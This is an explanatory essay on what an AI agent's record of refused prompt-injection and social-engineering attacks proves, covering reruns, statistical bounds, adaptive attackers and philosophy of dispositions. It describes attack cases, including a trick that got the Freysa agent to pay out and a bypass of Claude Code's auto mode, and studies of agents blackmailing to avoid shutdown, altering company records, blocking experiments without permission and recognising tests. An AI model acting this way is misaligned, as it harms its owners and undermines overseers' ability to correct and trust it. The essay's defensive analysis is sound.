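The results fit the agent's stated reason well. The agent nearly always stopped refusing when the address was correct, but it kept refusing when the analyst replaced one unknown address with another. It also answered a harmless question from the unknown address, so it wasn't refusing every request from a stranger.

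The agent refused slightly less often without the claim about authorization, so the claim may have made it more suspicious. But the difference is only three runs out of 20. If the claim had no effect, all three runs in which the agent complied would still fall in the same group about 23% of the time. The analyst would need more runs to tell whether the claim mattered.

The results also show that the defense would usually fail if a fraudster broke into the auditors' mailbox. The fraudster could then write from the correct address, and the agent would prepare the files about nine times out of ten, leaving the bookkeeper's approval as the only safeguard. An analyst should therefore record which changes a defense survived instead of only calling it "sound".

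In these reruns, it is safer to edit the email than to rewrite the agent's reasoning by hand. Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences into a model's reasoning had much less effect than having the model generate alternatives with the same meaning. The software that scores the reruns also needs checking. An early version of Rastogi's scoring rule sometimes recorded an option as the model's choice when the model had just rejected it. If uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

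### Finding a similar case that failed

Sometimes the logs already contain a comparison. One of the researchers separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. They ran on the same model, had the same owner and received the same request, so the difference must have come from their earlier conversations, their memory files, their separate machines or chance.

Mira said it had given more weight to the research context. The researcher had begun with a legitimate conversation about research, then asked for a list of files, then asked the agents to move one. Doug identified this sequence as an attempt to explore the system, while Mira said it had become comfortable with "just this small thing".

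Stated reasons can be unreliable, so the analyst should test this explanation too, by sending each agent the request 20 times in its original context. If both refuse about half the time, the original difference was probably chance. If Doug nearly always refuses and Mira nearly always complies, the analyst can swap their conversation histories, then their memory files, to see which change reverses the result. The analyst should also check whether Doug had already read the impostor's email, which arrived the same day, when the file request came, because an agent that has just encountered an attack may be more suspicious of the next message, whoever sends it.

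Analyzing Doug's refusal also requires a comparison with a legitimate request, because the study doesn't show how Doug would have answered a colleague with a good reason to move a file.

If no similar failure exists, an analyst can create one by rewording the attack until the agent complies, as the researcher did with the constitution. The most informative pair is the last version the agent refused and the first it obeyed, because they should differ the least. The analyst should run both several times to rule out chance.

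### Checking whether the lesson lasted

After their owner reminded them to deal with their email, Doug and Mira both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared Discord channel and discovered that they had answered the file request differently. Doug warned Mira that the request was social engineering, meaning manipulation of the agent rather than a technical attack. After some discussion, Mira announced a "lesson learned" and promised to stop complying with the researcher's requests about files.

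Shapira and colleagues looked for this new policy in Mira's memory files and couldn't find a lasting entry. An OpenClaw agent carries over between sessions only what it has written to a file. Without an entry, Mira might well have complied again the following week, although anyone reading the conversation would have thought it had learned something.

An entry alone wouldn't have been enough either. OpenClaw automatically loads the agent's long-term memory file only in private sessions, so a lesson in that file might be missing when a stranger makes the same request in a shared channel. Agents also keep daily notes, but they apparently read them only because their default instructions tell them to. The analyst therefore needs to check that the agent wrote the lesson down, that the software loaded it in the next relevant conversation, and that the agent acted on it. The last check requires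 another rerun, with the same request sent in a new session.

Good records make the first check fairly easy. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) shows 707 edits that Ash, Doug and Mira made to their files over 22 days, including 71 to the long-term memory file. It also shows which core files changed during the sessions linked to each case. A firm could keep a similar history for its own agent by saving a copy of the memory files after every change.

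A lesson that lasts can also cause trouble. Doug's warning inspired the researchers to test whether agents would also spread false accusations. After the two weeks ended, one researcher posed as Ash's owner and invented an emergency in which a named person was threatening him. Ash sent the accusation to its entire mailing list within minutes. It would have posted the accusation on Moltbook too, but its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason.

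Shapira and colleagues ask whether agents should notify their owners, and perhaps get approval, before changing a policy on something critical. In the payroll case, the agent probably should. If it decides after one fraudulent email to distrust anyone who claims to be an auditor, the bookkeeper should find out before the real auditors write.

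## What a run of successful defenses proves

Reruns like those of the payroll email can show why an agent refused one attack. Before the bookkeeper gives her agent access to more sensitive files, she also needs to know how often it will fail, and her only evidence may be a run of refusals with no known failures. Statisticians have a simple formula for what such a run shows, but it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working and that the attempts are independent. Attackers tend to break both assumptions.

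### No failures in n attempts

Suppose each attack has the same unknown chance p of succeeding. The agent refuses one attack with probability 1 − p, and it refuses n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A long run of refusals is therefore unlikely if p is large. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

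The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for long runs the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Refusals in a row | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ash refused at least 14 versions of the fake system update. Even if these had been independent attacks, an agent that gives in to 19% of attacks would refuse all of them about one time in twenty. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts with no failures. With one failure in 30,000, the tester can show only that the rate is below about 1.6 in 10,000, and would need about 47,000 attempts in total, with no further failures, to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

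The formula also assumes that any failure would have been recorded. A collection that accepts only refusals can't contain failures, so a vendor who publishes 1,000 refusals in such a collection has shown nothing about the failure rate. A firm's own record has a milder version of this problem, because some failures look like completed work. If the firm would notice only one failure in four, the upper bound on its failure rate after 1,000 attacks with no recorded failures is 1.2% instead of 0.3%.

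### Adding what the owner already believed

A 95% bound is easy to misread. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's failure rate is below 19%. A statement of that kind requires Bayes' rule, which starts from how plausible each possible failure rate seemed before the evidence came in (the prior). The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n refusals and no failures, it gives:

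chance that the next attack succeeds = 1 / (n + 2)

chance that the agent refuses all of the next m attacks = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 14 refusals, the chance that the next attack succeeds is about 6%, and there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 18%, which is close to the earlier bound. But the chance that the agent refuses another 14 attacks is only 15/29, or 52%. Longer runs don't improve the odds of repeating a run of the same length. An agent that has refused 10,000 attacks has an almost exactly even chance of refusing the next 10,000.

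An owner with a more optimistic prior gets a more reassuring answer. Suppose she starts out 95% sure that the rate is below 3%, with an average guess of 1%. After 14 refusals, she can be 95% sure that it is below 2.6%. Nearly all of her confidence comes from her prior rather than the refusals, so she should be able to explain what that prior is based on.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) applied this reasoning to safety-critical software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems*. Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if testers start with no strong opinion, a program that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. After a test of feasible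 length, testers could claim a billion hours without failure only if they had been nearly certain of it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and designs with backup components, and concluded that even all the evidence combined didn't solve the problem.

The same difficulty appears at the much lower standard of reliability that an email assistant needs. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm gets 20 manipulative emails a month and will tolerate an average of one leak every ten years. That allows one failure in 2,400 attacks. To show a failure rate that low with 95% confidence, the agent would have to refuse about 7,200 attacks in a row, which would take 30 years. The firm will have replaced the model many times by then, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each new version.

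Staged attacks are much faster. At HackMyClaw's cost of five cents an email, 7,200 emails would cost $360, but the result depends on how closely the staged attacks resemble real ones. Leveson's approach avoids most of this arithmetic. If the agent cannot send payroll files without the bookkeeper's approval, the firm doesn't need the model's failure rate to be as low as 1 in 2,400.

### A thousand refusals of ten tricks

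Staged attacks are usually variations on a few ideas. An agent that recognizes a fake auditor's story will probably refuse a hundred rewordings of it, while an agent that doesn't may give in to most of them. Each refusal therefore adds less evidence of the agent's security than it would if the attacks were independent.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they have a correction for it. When n attempts fall into groups of m, the number of independent attempts they are worth is roughly:

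n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. It is 0 if the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the others in its group, and 1 if attempts in the same group always have the same result. Suppose a tester writes 100 differently worded emails for each of ten tricks, and the agent refuses all 1,000.

| Correlation within a trick | Independent attempts the 1,000 are worth | Upper bound on the failure rate |
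|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 503 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The correction is rough because statisticians designed it for averages, not for records with no failures. A fuller model, which draws each trick's success rate from a beta distribution, gives a bound of about 6% at a correlation of 0.5. That is still about twenty times the bound the tester would get by ignoring the groups.

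A bigger difficulty is that nobody can estimate the correlation from a record without failures, because every outcome is the same. The tester has to use a value estimated from attacks that sometimes work, perhaps on an older model, and assume it still applies. The 0.5 used here is only an assumption. With that value, Ash's 14 refusals count as about two independent ones, and the bound rises from 19% to 80%.

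A tester can reduce this problem before the test by using more tricks and rewording each one fewer times. If the same 1,000 emails used 500 tricks, each worded two ways, they would be worth about 667 independent attempts, and the bound would be 0.45% instead of 14%. Some repetition is still useful, because an agent may refuse an email nine times out of ten, and a single try would probably miss the failure. But a new trick usually adds more evidence than a rewording of an old one, though it is much harder to think of.

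### Attackers who try again

The bookkeeper cares about whether an attacker ever gets the files, not whether one particular email works. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Even if an agent resists 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

For this reason, some developers now report results by number of attempts in their system cards, the documents they publish alongside a model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan selected attacks that tended to work on more than one model.

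| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, the strongest was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

The Fable 5.1 results fit the formula very well. Five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, so the formula predicts 0.7% after 10 attempts and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, it predicts about 5.8% for Opus 5 and 8.6% for Fable 5, somewhat more than Gray Swan measured. This is probably because successes clustered in a few scenarios, so many later attempts succeeded only where an earlier one already had.

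Clustering mattered much more in the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reports. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding within 24 tries. The measured success rate was only 78.6% after 200 tries, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's newer version of the test has 14 scenarios. Attacks without safeguards therefore probably succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed on all 200 tries in the other three. With so few scenarios, the true share in which an attack would succeed within 200 tries could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

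Correlation between attempts limits what an attacker gains by repeating a failed trick. If attempts succeed 1% of the time on average and don't improve, an attacker who makes 200 of them has at most an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attack success rate depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In a coding test in the same card, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of its attempts succeeded, but it got through at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 68%. The 2.68% is the relevant figure for a firm worried about a stray malicious web page, while the 68% is closer to what a firm needs if it is worried about a fraudster who has chosen it as a target.

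Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair, but an attacker can also send one email to each of 200 firms whose agents run on the same model, so no firm sees a second attempt. People are also unlikely to notice failed attempts if the agent raises no alert.

If the bookkeeper's firm does notice and blocks the attacker after five refusals, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 5% chance of success overall instead of 87%. Attackers can change addresses, so the firm would have to recognize the trick and not just the sender. Still, this is one of the few ways a record of refusals directly makes an agent's owner safer, without anybody retraining a model.

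### Attackers who learn

In November 2024, the creators of an agent called Freysa gave it control of a cryptocurrency wallet and told it never to give the money away. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message and try to talk it into a transfer. Most of each fee went into the prize, and the fee rose from about $10 to more than $400. Freysa refused 481 messages. The sender of the 482nd convinced it that the function for sending money was for receiving it, then offered a donation. Freysa called the function and paid out about $47,000.

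After 481 refusals, the 95% upper bound on Freysa's failure rate was 0.6%. The loss is consistent with that figure, since an agent with a constant failure rate of 0.2% would lose about once in 500 messages. But a constant rate is a poor description of what happened, because players could read the earlier attempts, and anyone about to spend hundreds of dollars on one message had good reason to study them. The winning message would also probably have worked again for the next person who copied it. The 481 refusals measured how well Freysa resisted the messages people had thought of so far.

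Something similar happened when the researcher kept rewording the rules in Ash's "constitution" until Ash obeyed. Refusals can help the attacker, who learns from each one what doesn't work.

In *The attacker moves second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). For most of these defenses, the reported attack success rate had been close to zero, but the original tests had mostly used fixed collections of attacks. The new tests used attackers that adjusted to each defense, including search programs, models trained by trial and error, and people competing for prizes. Against most of the defenses, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. The earlier results may still have been accurate for the attacks used in those tests.

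Anthropic reports a similar jump for its own models. Gray Swan built a stronger version of the automated attacker for the coding test, training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The 40 scenarios and the models stayed the same.

| Model, with reasoning on and no injection detectors | Attempts that succeeded, earlier attacker | Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
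| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same scenarios it used for the test, so these rates don't estimate how often an attacker unfamiliar with them would succeed. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test. Anthropic also lowers the attack success rate for Opus 5 to 18.21% by adding detectors that scan what the tools return.

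A test with no failures can become outdated just as quickly. Claude Code has an "auto mode" that scans incoming material for injections and blocks actions that look dangerous. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models in this mode. The attacks came from 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs had kept from Anthropic, each run ten times. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, but 4% if the ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way.

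On August 26, 2026, about six weeks after the date of the versions in that test, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that one version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs. Another version, tried in two configurations, succeeded in three of five runs with one and four of five with the other. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) calls Rehberger one of the most credible researchers in the field. He also notes that in a few cases auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code.

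With only five runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far above the upper bound from the 720 refusals, so the small test was enough to show that the larger one didn't cover this attack.

Developers and security companies seem to be aware of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that the scores are too close to perfect to be informative, and describes training a model to attack its other models. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned about the company's alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* advertises its benchmark of office tasks as the only known one with any successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.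 PromptArmor sells security products, so it has an interest in that claim. If it is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks and failed only when tested against different ones.

To be useful, a claim about an agent's robustness should specify the attacker and the effort as well as the result. "No attack succeeded" is nearly meaningless, whereas a buyer can compare "An automated attacker trained on earlier models made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 27 scenarios" with the attackers it expects. For human attackers, effort can be measured in hours or prize money. The average number of tries that teams in LLMail-Inject needed to beat each defense also measures effort, although it leaves out the teams that never succeeded.

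### Comparing agents

If two agents face the same attacks, their records can be good evidence that one is more robust than the other, even when the records can't establish either agent's failure rate. Suppose a firm sends 500 attacks to both agents. Most fail against both, so they don't show which agent is better. Twelve attacks fool only agent A, and two fool only agent B. If the agents were equally robust, each of these 14 attacks would be as likely to fool one as the other, and a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. The firm can be fairly confident that B is better against attacks like these, as long as the 14 aren't rewordings of one trick.

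Small differences in the number of successful attacks don't show which agent resists attacks better. In a test of agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, Anthropic counted two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, and says the difference can't be told apart from noise. If no attack succeeds against either of two agents, the results don't show which is better at resisting them.

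The choice of attacks can also favor one agent. People in Gray Swan's competitions write attacks for particular models, and those models then tend to do worse on a benchmark made from the attacks. Anthropic therefore reports only on models that weren't targets in the competitions. Even a fair comparison applies only to the attacker in the test. Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier coding attacker, but less robust against the stronger one.

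The coding results also partly reflect a second model. When a separate classifier flags a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. If those requests are treated as independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. If they were spread evenly over the 40 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5 within each scenario, the bound is nearly 4%. They also may not have been the hardest requests, because the classifier determined which ones Fable 5.1 answered. A firm that records its own agent's defenses should note which model handled each message, since otherwise it may credit the wrong model.

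### Trends over time

A firm can check whether an update has made its agent worse by keeping a set of attacks that the agent refused and rerunning them on every new version. If the March version refused an attack email 100 times out of 100 and the April version gives in 5 times out of 100, the update is the likely cause. If nothing had changed, all five failures would fall in the April runs only about 3% of the time. A firm that reruns 200 different emails this way should still expect a few false alarms at that level, so it should repeat the test on any email that looks worse before blaming the update.

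The set is much less useful for showing improvement. An agent that already refuses everything in it can't score higher. If the developer has trained the new version on those attacks, a perfect score shows only that the training worked on them. A firm that wants to measure progress has to keep some attacks away from the developer and write new ones regularly.

Counts of live refusals are harder to interpret because, as with yearly counts of recorded failures, a rise may come from a change in the attackers rather than in the agent.

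### Finding what nobody has tested

A record of refusals is perhaps most useful for showing where evidence is missing. Suppose the firm stages 1,000 attacks on the bookkeeper's agent, and the agent refuses them all. The table shows the bound for each place where the attack could be hidden, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Where the attack was | Refusals | Upper bound on the failure rate |
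|---|---|---|
| Text of an email | 900 | 0.3% |
| Attachment | 80 | 3.7% |
| Calendar invitation | 20 | 14% |
| Shared document | 0 | 100% |
| All places together | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The overall bound of 0.3% holds only if real attacks arrive through the same channels, and in the same proportions, as the staged ones. If an attacker puts the instructions in a shared document, the firm knows nothing about how the agent will respond. Staging another 100 attacks in email text would lower the bound for email from 0.33% to 0.30%, while staging 100 in shared documents would lower the bound for shared documents from 100% to 3%.

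Published results vary in the same way. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the model's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection but 97.13% against injections that arrive through outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model. The lower score is the relevant one for the bookkeeper's agent, which spends its day reading outside content. A single score can't show whether the remaining 2.87% is an independent chance per attempt, but if it were, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

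In Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1, the 1.0% success rate after 15 attempts is an average over very different settings. The rate was 4.1% when the agent worked through a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

A firm can also estimate what share of future attacks will be of a kind it hasn't seen. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next item in a sample belongs to a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. If the firm's log holds 1,000 real attacks, and 40 families of similar texts appear in it only once each, about 4% of future attacks will belong to families the firm has never seen. The agent's refusals of familiar attacks are weak evidence about how it will handle these new ones. The estimate assumes that attackers keep choosing from the same mix of attacks, so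 it will be too low for an attacker who is deliberately looking for something new.

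## Whether a record reveals a reliable disposition

Even a good estimate of how many future attacks will be new doesn't show how the agent will respond to them. To predict that from past refusals, the bookkeeper has to assume that the refusals came from a lasting tendency in the agent, which philosophers call a disposition, and that this tendency will also operate in conditions the agent hasn't met. Because a disposition concerns what an agent would do, and a track record covers only what it did, an agent could have a strong disposition to refuse fraud without ever having met a fraudster, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

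### Masks, finks and mimics

The simplest definition of a disposition is the simple conditional analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). Under this analysis, an object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a condition if and only if it would respond that way if the condition occurred. For example, an agent is disposed to refuse fraudulent requests for payroll files if it would refuse such a request if it received one.

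Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample, and AI agents provide a real version of each. A glass in thick packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it, but most people would call it fragile because the packing only masks its fragility. Similarly, an agent may be willing to send the payroll files even though a filter on outgoing mail stops every attempt.

The philosopher C. B. Martin described a dead wire connected to an "electro-fink", a device that makes the wire live when it senses that a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would therefore conduct electricity if touched, even though it is dead until then. The classifier that hands suspicious requests from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8 works similarly, since the attack itself causes one model to replace the other. The HackMyClaw agent was also "finkish", because the first few hundred attacks made it more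 suspicious of later ones.

Something can also mimic a disposition it doesn't have. In an example from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, an agent whose mail tool is broken can seem to refuse to send an email when it is actually unable to.

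Lewis amended the definition to deal with finks. In his version, an object has the disposition if, were it to keep the relevant internal property for long enough, that property would help cause the response. Giving each sender a fresh copy of the agent has a similar effect in a test. Critics point out that the amendment doesn't deal with masks and mimics.

Others defend the simple definition. Choi and Gundersen argue that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. A firm has to decide whether its record describes the model alone or the model together with its filters, even if it doesn't settle this dispute. A record of the whole system is no longer informative once an attacker finds a way around the filters.

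### Strength as a share of conditions

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, replaced the single "would" with a proportion, so that an object is disposed to respond to a condition if it would respond in a suitable share of the specific cases under that condition. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses the example that motivates this. A sturdy concrete block has one weak spot and breaks if it lands on a particular corner at the right angle and with the right force. Nobody would call the block fragile, because it survives nearly every other fall. The proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, because the more fragile glass would break in more cases.

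Vetter adds a complication about chance. An object might have a 99% chance of breaking in every possible fall, so that in no case is it strictly true that it would break, though it is surely fragile. She recommends counting individual possible outcomes instead of types of fall. An agent's response to a given email is partly a matter of chance too. For an agent, the strength of a disposition to refuse can be written as:

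strength = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here r is the share of runs in which the agent refuses under a given condition, and w is that condition's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent refuses 99% of fraudulent requests in a stranger's first message, 90% of those that follow a week of friendly correspondence, and 30% of those from a colleague's hijacked account. If 98% of attacks are first messages and the other two kinds make up 1% each, the strength is 98.2%. If all three kinds are weighted equally, it is 73%. A record of 1,000 attacks with the first mix would contain about 970 refusals of first messages and only three refusals of requests from hijacked accounts. Someone who read the refusals would see a very reliable agent and might not notice that it usually fails when the request comes from a hijacked account.

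The main difficulty with the proposal is choosing the weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to make sense of a proportion of infinitely many cases, especially when some cases should count for more than others. A firm can avoid the general problem by listing the conditions it cares about and publishing the weights with the result.

An agent's owner needs its refusal rate in the worst known condition as well as the weighted average. A fraudster who learns about the hijacked-account weakness will use it every time, so the relevant figure for that fraudster is 30%. The concrete block's owner can reasonably ignore its weak corner because nobody is trying to drop the block on it.

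Both figures require cases from a range of conditions. A firm could vary who seems to be asking, where the request appears, how long the conversation has lasted, what pressure the sender applies and how much the situation resembles a test. As with new tricks, testing a new condition usually adds more evidence than repeating tests in an old one.

### What psychologists learned about honesty

Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether people have dispositions such as honesty. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one setting was often honest in another. The average correlation between the tests was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means one result doesn't help predict another and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. In 1968, Walter Mischel reviewed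 decades of research on personality and concluded that such correlations rarely exceeded about 0.30.

Some philosophers and psychologists, known as situationists, concluded that circumstances explain behavior better than character does. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) recounts experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls seemed to make people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower seemed to make them less helpful. Critics question the experiments or redefine traits to allow for such influences.

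Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that psychologists were expecting too much from single acts. One act is like one question on an exam, and an average over many acts should be much more predictable. If single acts in different situations have a correlation of r, a standard formula gives the correlation between the averages of two sets of k acts:

correlation between averages = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

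If single acts correlate at 0.23, Hartshorne and May's figure, then two averages of ten separate acts each would correlate at 0.75, and two averages of 20 at 0.86. But an average of 20 acts would correlate at only 0.44 with the next single act, and averaging more acts cannot raise that above 0.48, the square root of 0.23.

Applied to agents, Epstein's reply supports using their past acts to predict which of two agents will refuse more fraudulent requests over a year of ordinary mail, provided those acts come from different situations. It gives much less support for predicting how either agent will handle one carefully prepared request for payroll files.

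### How consistent language models are

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions. They found that a model's behavior carried over from one conversation to a separate one almost perfectly for implicit bias, partly for honesty and not at all for sycophancy. They suggest that training fixes some behaviors while the immediate conversation determines others.

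Sycophancy is the closest of the four to giving in to a manipulator, so this is a bad sign for generalizing from a few refusals. But the comparison was between runs of the same model under different settings, so some models may still be more easily swayed than others on average.

Asking an agent about itself does not reliably reveal its disposition. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' descriptions of their own traits predicted their behavior about as well as chance for small and medium-sized models, and only modestly better for some of the largest. Kocielnik and colleagues found that questions about the specific behavior predicted it better, but mostly when the model could still see its answers. If the bookkeeper asks her agent whether it would ever send payroll files to a stranger, its answer may have little bearing on what it does the next day.

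Other experiments suggest that models also have broad tendencies. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for patterns of internal activity associated with five personality traits in a model with 8 billion parameters. When they strengthened or weakened these patterns, the model's advice shifted in the expected direction across a separate set of situations. Training can have a similar effect. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with none before. These experiments show that one change can shift many behaviors together, but they leave open whether an unmodified model behaves consistently enough for an owner to predict its next refusal.

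### Old scenarios and new ones

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which an agent learned from company emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. A 2026 experiment repeated the scenario with 22 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never attempted blackmail.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, then looked for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had to run an experiment that conflicted with concerns about the welfare of AI models, and the researchers counted how often it blocked or changed the experiment without permission. In another, the founder of a failing company had paid himself $35,000 and wanted the agent to help hide it from investors, and the researchers counted how often the agent altered company records. They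 ran each model 20 times per scenario.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All three models that never attempted blackmail failed at least one of the new tests. Across the 12 models that faced both new scenarios, the two failure rates have a correlation of about −0.14, so a model's result in one barely helped predict its result in the other. With only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for failures and refined the scenarios against particular models, so the rates aren't a fair ranking. Neither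 scenario involves a stranger deceiving the agent.

The results look more consistent if Grok 4.3 is described as "obedient" and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as "independent", rather than as "safe" or "unsafe". Gordon Allport, an early theorist of personality, held that one trait can produce very different acts in different situations. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment but nearly always altered the records, and in both cases it was doing what its user wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often acted on its own ethical judgment. Claude Opus 4.7, which seldom interfered or altered the records, fits neither label well.

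An owner may not be able to tell from a record of refusals why an agent refused. If the agent refuses strangers out of loyalty to its owner, it may obey a thief who controls the owner's account. If it refuses because it judges the requests harmful, it may resist the thief but also refuse an unusual but honest request from its owner. The two agents could have identical records until one of these situations arises.

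### Rival explanations for a clean record

An agent may also have a record without failures for a narrower reason than a disposition to resist manipulation. It may have recognized a test, memorized a familiar attack or followed one sentence in its instructions. Or the record may come from a model that the vendor has since replaced. Reruns can separate these explanations because a different change should make refusals rarer under each one.

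| Source of the refusals | A change that should make them rarer | A change that should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Test recognition | Placing the attack among realistic everyday work | Rewording the attack in an obvious test |
| A memorized attack pattern | Presenting the same fraud in an unfamiliar form | Making the setting more realistic but keeping the wording |
| The system prompt | Removing the security instructions | Changing the attack but keeping the instructions |
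| A model version since replaced | Running the same cases on the current version | Repeating them on the old version |

### Test recognition

In the 2026 repeat of the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 100 of 100 runs and identified the scenario as a test. It did the same under five different sets of instructions. This is an impressive record in situations that look like tests, but an agent doing ordinary work, such as sorting a bookkeeper's mail, rarely encounters an affair, a shutdown and an opportunity for blackmail together.

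Anthropic chose not to publish full results from blackmail and similar tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often said it was being tested and the company didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models, couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to the model recognizing that it was being tested.

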